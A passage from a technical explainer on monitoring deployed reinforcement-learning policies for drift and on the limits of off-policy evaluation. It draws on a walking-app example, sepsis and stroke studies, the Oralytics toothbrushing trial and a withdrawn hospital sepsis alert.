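Once the target policy is running, the company can compare the policy's predicted value with the reward it earns. Suppose the prediction was 0.944 walks over two hours, with a standard error of 0.04, and 400 two-hour records after launch average 0.85, with a standard error of 0.034. If the company ignores the uncertainty in the prediction, the gap is 2.8 standard errors and looks like clear evidence of a problem. With both uncertainties included, the gap is only 1.8 standard errors.

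A real gap may come from drift, but it may also come from confounding or a logging bug that made the prediction wrong from the start. Keeping a random tenth of users on the old policy helps separate these causes. If prompts have stopped working, the old policy's value also drops, from 0.84 to 0.575. If that value stays at 0.84, the prediction was probably wrong or the new policy is causing the drift.

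When the model predicts a probability for each outcome, Franck and colleagues offer a more sensitive check, which applies a CUSUM to the evidence that predictions no longer match outcomes. The chart could, for example, look for a halving of the odds of a walk. Halving the odds turns a predicted probability of 0.6 into 0.43, so a missed walk adds $\ln(0.57/0.4)\approx0.36$ to the sum. After a prediction of 0.2, a missed walk adds only 0.11 because it is less surprising. If more users are weary and the model predicts fewer walks accordingly, the lower average does not count as an error. The predictions must be well calibrated when monitoring starts, and the image classifier in their example needed a separate correction to meet this requirement.

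The reward measurement can drift too. A lower score from a language-model judge may mean worse answers or a stricter judge. Li's method attributes a change to the judge if its scores on a fixed set of human-rated answers also change. When Li gave the judge a stricter scoring prompt, the method identified the cause in 110 of 120 runs on responses and in all 120 on summaries. In a test with an artificial shift, only 50 fixed answers and less frequent checks, it wrongly attributed most changes in the judge to the system. A company could similarly test a wristband on a treadmill over a known number of steps.

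**Effective sample size.** If the behaviour policy keeps changing, recent logs may become useless for evaluating a candidate policy. In the app, a thousand twelve-hour days are worth about 25 equally weighted ones when the behaviour policy prompts half the time. If an update lowers that rate to 40%, the effective sample size drops to about two. A falling effective sample size is an early warning that overlap is getting worse, but it doesn't detect a change in how people respond, because the weights don't depend on rewards.

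**Logged action probabilities.** *Fixed-Horizon Self-Normalized Inference for Adaptive Experiments via Martingale AIPW/DML with Logged Propensities* (2026) groups decisions by their logged probability and compares the average probability in each group with how often the action occurred. If a system logs a 0.5 probability of sending a prompt at each of 400 decisions, we would expect 200 prompts, with a standard deviation of 10. If a bug halves the real probability, the system will send only about 100. Repeating the check for each software version can reveal errors in opposite directions that cancel within a group.

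*Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016) uses the rule that importance weights should average 1 for any new policy. This check is weak for long trajectories. If the app prompts 48% of the time instead of 50%, the daily weights average 0.75, but with a thousand days the standard error is 0.2, so the gap from 1 could be chance. The hourly ratios average 0.976 with a standard error of about 0.005, which makes the bug easy to detect. Neither check detects confounding when analysts estimate the probabilities from the log, as the example with the coaches showed and as *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) proves.

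### Late outcomes and rare harms

Checks on rewards can't run until the rewards arrive. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, studied 1.35 million loans in yearly groups, where performance is known only after borrowers have repaid or defaulted. Their rule first measures how much the inputs have changed since the previous year. When the change is moderate, the rule corrects the predicted probabilities only if they were already inaccurate. When the change is severe, it retrains the model. This cut retraining costs by about 73% compared with retraining every year, with a modest loss in the model's ability to rank borrowers by risk.

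But their rule does nothing when the inputs hardly change, even if performance has fallen. It would miss borrowers with the same incomes and debts who had become more likely to default, or app users who had stopped responding to prompts. Input tests can give an early warning, but a later drop in performance still needs a response, even if the inputs haven't changed. Early results can also be biased, because loans that default quickly are the first to show an outcome. Comparing loans of the same age avoids this bias.

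An increase in a rare harm also takes a long time to detect, because so few cases occur. Suppose the probability of a serious harm doubles from 1 in 1,000 decisions to 2 in 1,000. The earlier bound on detection time implies that even the best test with a 5% false-alarm limit needs about 7,700 decisions on average, during which about 15 people come to harm. A record of 1,000 decisions without any harm doesn't rule out the doubled rate, since it is compatible with a rate of up to about 3 in 1,000. Monitoring a more common warning sign, such as mildly low blood sugar, can be faster if its link with the serious harm stays the same.

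### Requiring agreement or acting on one alarm

Suppose three independent detectors each have a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a certain change. If all three must raise an alarm, false alarms almost disappear, but the chance of detection falls to 51%. If any one alarm is enough, the chance of detection rises to 99% and the false-alarm rate to 14%. Requiring all three alarms works much worse when only one detector is sensitive to the change, because the chance of detection is then only 0.2%.

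In *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles*, Weiß, Hosahalli Prakash and colleagues (2026) monitored the processor and memory use of seven services behind a self-parking system. They used a Page–Hinkley test to detect changes in averages, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to detect changes in the distributions of individual variables, and a test based on the Mahalanobis distance to detect unusual combinations of variables. They required agreement among the tests because a false alarm could trigger unnecessary retraining. After a real software update, all three signalled a change within about 10 minutes.

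Before the update, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic was 0.1475, just below its threshold of 0.15, so that test alone might have raised frequent false alarms. However, the update was the only real change in the study and altered averages, shapes and combinations at once, so the study provides no evidence about changes that only one of the tests can detect.

When missing a change is dangerous, acting on any one alarm is safer, and the company can control false alarms by giving each detector a stricter threshold. With three detectors at 1.67% each, the total false-alarm rate is at most 5%, whether or not they are independent. BFAR sets a common threshold for several tests directly and loses less statistical power when the tests overlap. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that combining monitors for erratic movements with monitors for lack of progress on the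 task led to earlier and more reliable intervention than using either kind alone.

| Signal | What it catches best | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM or Page–Hinkley on rewards | A lasting change in average reward | Changes that cancel in the average |
| Weighted rewards within episodes | Small drops at steps with little noise | Drops that coincide with gains at heavily weighted steps |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov on each input | A new user mix or a sensor fault that alters one variable | New combinations of inputs, changed responses to actions |
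| MMD on all inputs together | New combinations of inputs | Changed responses to actions |
| Edit distance between paths | Changed transitions under a fixed policy | Changed rewards |
| Predicted against realised reward | Changed responses to actions, a wrong original estimate | Errors that cancel, harms too recent or too rare to show |
| Effective sample size | Loss of overlap after a policy update | Changes in transitions, rewards or sensors |
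| Action frequencies and average weights | Wrong logged probabilities | Confounding, changes in how people respond |
| Fixed cases with known answers | A drifting sensor or judge | Changes in the system itself |

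## Medical records and live deployments

Researchers often use medical records to propose new treatment policies and estimate how well they would work, without trying them on patients. Three studies from 2026 show that such estimates can be badly wrong even without drift. A disappointing result after launch is therefore weak evidence of drift unless the original estimate was sound.

### A sepsis policy evaluated on about two patients

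In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with fluids and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) presents a policy that chooses one of 25 dose combinations every four hours. A language model trained to imitate doctors samples eight suggestions, and the policy picks the one ranked highest by a second network, which was trained on records of who survived.

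This design gives the exact action probabilities that importance weighting needs. Let $F$ be the probability that a single suggestion ranks no higher than a given action, and $F^-$ the probability that it ranks strictly lower. The policy then chooses that action with probability

$$F^8-(F^-)^8.$$

The formula also shows why the policy is hard to evaluate. When the language model suggests an action 10% of the time, the policy chooses it 57% of the time if it is ranked first, but only about 0.3% of the time if it is in the middle of the ranking. A single decision can therefore multiply a patient's weight by 5.7 or by 0.03, and the average stay had about ten decisions.

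Pei and colleagues evaluated the policy on 500 held-out patients from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital. Survival counted as +1 and death as −1, with a discount of 1% per decision. One of their two estimators was fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), which trains a network $Q$ to predict the final outcome from each situation and dose. It works backwards from the end of the stay, because the training target at each step is

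$$r+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,Q(s',a'),$$

the present reward plus the discounted prediction for the next situation $s'$ under the target policy. FQE needs no importance weights, but it has to extrapolate wherever doctors rarely did what the policy would do. The other estimator, a doubly robust one, starts from FQE's predictions and uses importance weights to correct their errors.

| Policy | Doubly robust estimate | FQE estimate | Effective sample size |
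|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 0.667 | 0.567 | 500 |
| New policy | 0.881 | 0.685 | 1.9 |
| Language model without training on doctors' choices | 0.181 | 0.308 | 2.1 |
| Earlier type of reinforcement learning | −0.517 | 0.646 | 1.0 |
| Random doses | −1.498 | 0.395 | 1.0 |

The new policy's estimated advantage over the doctors was 0.214, with a 95% interval from 0.091 to 0.300. But the effective sample size was 1.9, and one patient accounted for two thirds of the total weight. With weights this uneven, the doubly robust estimator can produce impossible values. For random doses it gave −1.498, although no outcome is worse than −1.

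The estimate for the new policy is also hard to believe. With stays of this length, a policy would score about 0.92 if every patient survived. Taken literally, the new policy's score of 0.881 would mean that about 2% of patients die, whereas 15% of the actual patients died. Pei and colleagues warn readers not to interpret their values as changes in mortality.

They consider agreement between the two estimators more informative than either estimate alone, but both use FQE's predictions and so can share its errors. For the doctors' own policy, the easiest case to evaluate, every weight is 1, so the doubly robust estimate of 0.667 should be close to their patients' actual average. FQE gives 0.567, an error of about 0.10. That is nearly as large as the 0.118 gain FQE finds for the new policy, although such errors may partly cancel when comparing policies.

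Even a network trained only to imitate the doctors had an effective sample size of 2.5. If each decision keeps 57% of the effective sample, ten decisions leave about 0.4% of it, or two patients out of 500. Pei and colleagues limited each importance ratio to between 1/20 and 20, which changed 47% of the new policy's ratios. The estimate was 0.881 with this limit and 0.877 without it, but the similarity is not reassuring when so few patients determine the result.

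They also tested the approach on 571 patients at a hospital in Beijing, where 34% of patients died. This time they blended each policy with the doctors' behaviour until the weights were reasonably even. The estimated advantage fell to 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172, so the only estimate with adequate overlap showed no clear benefit. The blending may not explain the whole drop, because the hospitals differ in other ways and the Beijing policy chose only vasopressor doses.

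### When prognosis looks like benefit

A much larger dataset doesn't remove the danger. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) studied 44,894 patients in a South Korean stroke registry, all admitted since 2018. The policy chose among six combinations of drugs, mostly ones that prevent further blood clots, once in the acute phase and again at discharge. The reward was based mainly on a disability score three months later, from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

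Importance weighting was useless here, because the effective sample size was 0.21% of the true number, so Rhee relied on FQE. The apparent gain over the doctors depended on how the reward treated each patient's prognosis at admission:

| Reward | Apparent gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | 0.0069 | 0.048 |
| The same, with a penalty for early worsening | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |
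| Disability at three months, minus prognosis | 0.0033 | 0.132 |
| Disability and early worsening, both minus prognosis | 0.0025 | 0.291 |
| Disability at one year | 0.0133 | 0.001 |
| Disability at one year, minus prognosis | −0.0004 | 0.843 |

Rhee trained a model to predict three-month disability from 743 facts known before treatment. The model explained 70% of the variation. To remove the effect of prognosis from the reward, Rhee used the difference between the actual and predicted scores as the reward.

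Subtracting a prediction of this kind should not change a correct comparison of two fixed policies, because both would treat the same patients and both values would fall by the same amount. If the estimated gain shrinks, FQE may have attributed differences between patients to the policy. Suppose doctors mostly give a certain drug to people with mild strokes. A regression that doesn't fully separate mild strokes from severe ones will attribute some of the better recovery of patients with mild strokes to the drug, and a policy that prescribes it more often will look better than it is.

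Rhee calls this reward-embedded confounding. The E-value, a common sensitivity check, measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to affect both treatment and outcome to explain away a result. The gain of 0.0101 had an E-value of about 18, which would normally make a result look very robust. But the check doesn't cover this problem, because the records included each stroke's severity.

The evidence for this explanation is good but not conclusive. The versions of the reward differ in more than the prognosis, since the standard version also has an extra penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery. The algorithm learned a separate policy for each reward. When Rhee removed the prognosis from the three-month score but not from the penalty for early worsening, the gain of 0.0101 became a loss of 0.0065. The p-values are probably too small because they come from 15 overlapping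 splits of the same patients.

Two other checks support the conclusion that there was little to gain. With a method that estimates treatment effects without reinforcement learning, most of the benefit also disappeared after the adjustment, and a direct analysis showed no significant reduction in further strokes. The adjustment may remove some real benefit, at most 27% by Rhee's estimate, and correcting for that would raise the gain from 0.0033 to about 0.0045. The smallest difference that matters to patients is one point of disability, or 0.167 on this scale, and even the most significant three-month result was only 6% of that.

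The study provides little evidence about long sequences of decisions, because 98% of the recorded features were the same at both decision points. Doctors at these hospitals also followed guidelines closely, which left little room for improvement.

### Records that reverse cause and effect

Patient records are irregularly timed, but most methods expect evenly spaced steps. Researchers therefore often average measurements and doses over fixed windows, typically four hours long in sepsis studies. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) show in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* that this averaging can make a treatment appear to cause the problem that prompted it.

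Suppose a patient's glucose is high at 10:05 and a nurse raises the insulin dose at 10:19. To avoid using information from after a decision, researchers pair each window's doses with measurements from the window before. If the windows run from 6:00 to 10:00 and from 10:00 to 14:00, they pair the higher dose with the normal glucose readings from before 10:00. The high reading counts as part of the next state, so it seems to follow the extra insulin.

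Frost and colleagues measured how often grouping records into time windows puts events in the wrong order, using data from 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions. They found 39,342 cases in which high glucose led to a higher dose, half of them within 14 minutes, and 2,049 in which low glucose led to a lower one. Over 70% of these pairs fell within a single window and so appeared in the wrong order. This roughly matches the timing, since two events 14 minutes apart have a 77% chance of falling in the same one-hour window and a 94% chance with four-hour windows. Averaging within windows also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low glucose.

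To see how this affects evaluation, they used a simulator of type 1 diabetes that US regulators accept in place of animal studies. The time between decisions varied at random from ten minutes to two hours. They trained three algorithms on the original records and on versions with regular timings, 50 times each, and ran the resulting policies on six simulated patients not in the training data.

With four-hour windows, every algorithm did worse than the policy that had produced the data, and up to 60% worse than the same algorithm trained on the original records. On a scale where 1 is the value of the policy that produced the data and 0 is the value of random doses, FQE predicted values of 1.5 to 3 for policies that actually scored 1 or less. FQE's predictions for the two reinforcement-learning algorithms were reasonably accurate when Frost and colleagues trained and evaluated on the original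 timings.

This is misspecification, because the simulated patients never changed, but after launch it would look like a sudden drop in performance. The size of the error may differ in real hospitals. Averaging may discard a larger share of the information in the simulator, which has few measurements, and real doctors time their decisions according to the patient's condition, not at random.

Shorter windows may help. Sun and Tang (2026), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, found that one-hour and two-hour steps gave the best and most stable results overall, although the pattern varied with how they trained the policies. Their evidence is retrospective, so it doesn't show which step length would be best for patients. Pei and colleagues used four-hour windows and paired doses with earlier measurements in the same way, so their sepsis data may also contain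 reversed pairs.

Merging records can also make a policy's value impossible to determine from any amount of data. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove this for single decisions. The value is guaranteed to be recoverable only if, for each action, all the situations merged into one record have the same importance weight.

Suppose people spend half of their hours at home and half at the office, and the walking app prompts them half of the time in each place. The target policy would prompt them only at home. In one possible world, people walk if they are prompted at home or not prompted at the office. In another, they walk if they are not prompted at home or are prompted at the office. In both worlds, a published log that omits location would show people walking after half of the prompts and in half of the hours without one. But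 the target policy would lead to a walk every hour in the first world and no walks in the second.

The remedy is to keep the distinctions that the evaluation needs. Lee and colleagues added a label with up to 64 categories to data from a video app, which reduced the remaining ambiguity in policy comparisons by a median of 93% across 24 tests.

### The Oralytics trial

Oralytics, the toothbrushing app, is one of the best-documented cases of a learning algorithm in a health trial. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) describes its planning and monitoring. Each participant got an electric toothbrush with sensors. Twice a day, an hour before the usual brushing time, the algorithm decided whether the app should send a prompt.

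Before the trial, the team could not use OPE to estimate the effect of prompts. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) reports that the earlier study that informed the design followed 32 people for 28 days but sent them no messages. Its log therefore had no overlap with any policy that sends prompts, and the team also had to rely on experts in oral and behavioural health.

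The algorithm used the time of day, recent brushing, the number of recent prompts and whether the person had opened the app the day before. It treated each decision separately, so it would not have accounted for any fatigue that prompts cause later. The team therefore lowered the reward for some prompts, for example when someone was already brushing well and had received many messages. The algorithm updated its estimates every Sunday using all the data so far.

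The team tested the system on 10 people in spring 2023. Trella and colleagues report that the main trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 participants, each for 70 days. At two decisions per participant per day, this gives about 11,000 decisions.

Each time the algorithm ran, it produced a schedule for the next 70 days, so a phone that lost contact with the server would keep sending prompts. The first day of the schedule used current data. The rest of the first two weeks used the latest available brushing data and assumed that the person hadn't opened the app. After that, the probability of a prompt was 0.5. If any step of the calculation failed, the whole schedule used a probability of 0.5. The system stored malformed new data but didn't learn from them.

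This fallback also helps later evaluation, because when each prompt is sent with probability 0.5, the importance ratio for a single decision can't exceed 2. The team also kept the algorithm's own probabilities away from 0 and 1, and saved those probabilities with the raw sensor data, random seeds and software versions.

**Monitoring.** The team sorted possible faults into three levels:

| Level | Meaning | Example | Response |
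|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Threatens participants or the data's scientific value | Far too many prompts, or a database that fails to save | Immediate email and urgent repair |
| Yellow | Stops the algorithm from learning or personalizing | Missing sensor data | Immediate email, repair less urgent because the fallback is running |
| Green | Affects the analysis after the trial | A failed request from another part of the system | A record of who was affected and when |

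By spring 2024, the algorithm had caused no red faults. A yellow fault appeared as more people joined the trial, because the algorithm began to exceed the limit on data requests per minute and received empty replies. This kind of fault is easy to miss in a pilot with 10 people. The automatic check detected the unreadable replies, and the team changed how the system requested data.

The blank schedules mentioned earlier were a green fault. The algorithm was working, but the program that passed its schedules to the phones didn't wait long enough to receive them all. Staff noticed on a dashboard that only a small fraction of participants had prompts scheduled, and engineers fixed the fault on the next business day. The fallback couldn't help because the failure came after the algorithm had run. For the affected participants, the true probability of a prompt was zero whatever the algorithm had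 calculated, so an analyst has to exclude or correct those decisions.

The checks that Trella and colleagues describe cover software, data and the number of prompts. None of them compares people's responses with the model's predictions, as the reward monitors described earlier would. The weekly updates could adapt to a change in responses, but because they used the whole history, they would adapt only slowly if the change came late in the trial.

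Everyone in the main trial used the app, so the results can't show whether people brush better with it than without it. But the algorithm chose at random, with known probabilities, whether to send each prompt, so analysts can estimate a prompt's effect on the next brushing. In *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024), Trella, Zhang and colleagues used resampling to assess the algorithm's design and announced a second phase, a randomized controlled trial, for spring 2025.

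### A hospital alert that stopped working

The best-known case of a hospital withdrawing a model after its patients changed involves a prediction model, not a treatment policy. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) reports that in April 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital's committee for clinical AI decided to switch off a widely used sepsis alert made by the software company Epic Systems. The alert had started to raise spurious alarms as the COVID-19 pandemic changed who was in the hospital, and fever was no longer linked to bacterial sepsis as it had been before.

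This case shows that drift can make a medical model unusable within weeks. It isn't an example of a failed off-policy estimate, because nobody had used OPE to approve the alert. Detecting the same problem in a treatment policy would probably be harder, because doctors can soon tell whether a patient with an alert has sepsis, but they can't observe how that patient would have done on a different treatment.

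### What to do after an alarm

When an alarm could mean that patients are being harmed, the team should first return to a known policy, even before it has found the cause. This only helps if the drift hasn't made the known policy much worse too. Falling back also means the team stops collecting data about the new policy, so it can't tell whether the problem has gone away. A fallback that still makes some choices at random, as in Oralytics, avoids this difficulty where random choices are safe.

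The next step is to check the data pipeline. This is usually easier than checking people's behaviour, and a pipeline fault can look like any kind of drift. Both faults described in Oralytics came from communication between programs. The team should compare what the algorithm chose, what the system delivered and what the log recorded, because an error can enter at any of these points.

If the pipeline is sound, the team can limit the new policy to situations where the evidence still supports it, or blend it with the old policy, as Pei and colleagues did in Beijing. In the walking app, a blend halfway between the two policies prompts 65% of the time. It gives up some of the possible benefit but is much easier to evaluate, because a thousand twelve-hour days from the old policy are worth about 355 equally weighted days, compared with 25 for a full switch to the new policy.

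The team also needs new data from randomly chosen actions. If 500 people use the app for 12 hours a day and it randomizes 5% of those hours, it collects about 150 randomized prompts a day. The earlier example needed 385 prompted hours on each side to detect a drop in the walking rate from 60% to 50%. Collecting 385 new prompted hours would take about three days, or longer if the hours are dependent. In intensive care, choosing doses at random may be unethical outside a formal trial, and collecting enough patients could take years.

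The last step is to re-evaluate the policy on rewards collected after the change, for example with the regression-assisted method described earlier. If the policy's new estimated value is no better than the fallback's, the policy should stay off.

### Staged evidence and regulation

Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, proposes six stages of evidence for treatment policies, health apps and hospital operations. OPE belongs to the third stage:

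| Stage | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the model describe the real decision? | Reasons for the chosen states, actions and rewards |
| Identification | Can old data support the comparison? | Checks of coverage, confounding, missing data and timing |
| Estimation | Does the policy improve the expected outcome? | Several off-policy estimators with their uncertainty |
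| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Tests on subgroups, other rewards and shifted conditions |
| Prospective study | Does the policy help in practice? | Silent trials, randomized trials, gradual introduction |
| Monitoring after launch | Does the benefit last? | Outcome tracking, responses to drift, repeated audits |

In a silent trial, the system makes recommendations that nobody sees. This can expose faults in the data and changes in the patients, but it can't show whether following the recommendations would help.

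A prospective study is also necessary because doctors may ignore or change the system's recommendations. If they accept 60% of them, patients receive a mixture of the new policy and the doctors' own choices. An estimate for the new policy alone doesn't apply to that mixture, especially if doctors reject recommendations mostly for their sickest patients.

Zhao recommends responding to serious drift with a review, a return to an earlier policy or a new prospective evaluation. This fits the responses above, but the paper gives no thresholds for serious drift or insufficient overlap. Rhee's six-step checklist is more specific, requiring an effective sample size of at least 10% of the true sample size before anyone relies on importance weighting. The sepsis policy, at 0.4%, would fail. The checklist comes from a single registry, and Rhee says it still needs testing elsewhere.

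Regulators address drift through the way they approve software updates. In guidance finalized in December 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration describes predetermined change control plans for medical devices that use AI. In such a plan, the manufacturer states which changes it may make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. If the agency authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

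Such a plan could allow retraining after drift and require the new version to pass a test. A prediction model can be tested on recent patients with known outcomes. For a treatment policy, those patients' doctors may have chosen differently than the policy would, so the test could have the same problems as the original off-policy estimate.

### How rarely anyone checks an estimate against the result

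Very little published evidence links an off-policy estimate to the result after launch. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies from 2016 to 2026 that used reinforcement learning on existing health data. Only three tested their policies in a prospective trial with people, and two more used a simulator. The other 45 used only historical data, and 43 of the 50 used data with artificially regular timings.

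Even a prospective trial fills this gap only if its report compares the result with an estimate made beforehand. Frost and colleagues made this comparison in their simulator and found that FQE was too optimistic. Zhao notes that failed deployments often go unpublished, so the published comparisons may make off-policy estimates look more reliable than they are.

Part of the reason is the size of the trials needed. To detect a fall in mortality from 15% to 12% with 80% power, a randomized trial needs about 2,000 patients in each group. Taken literally, the sepsis estimate is a fall from 15% to 2%, which a trial could detect with the same power using only about 70 patients in each group. Even for a trial that small, doctors would first need better evidence that the policy is safe to try than an estimate with an effective sample size of two patients.
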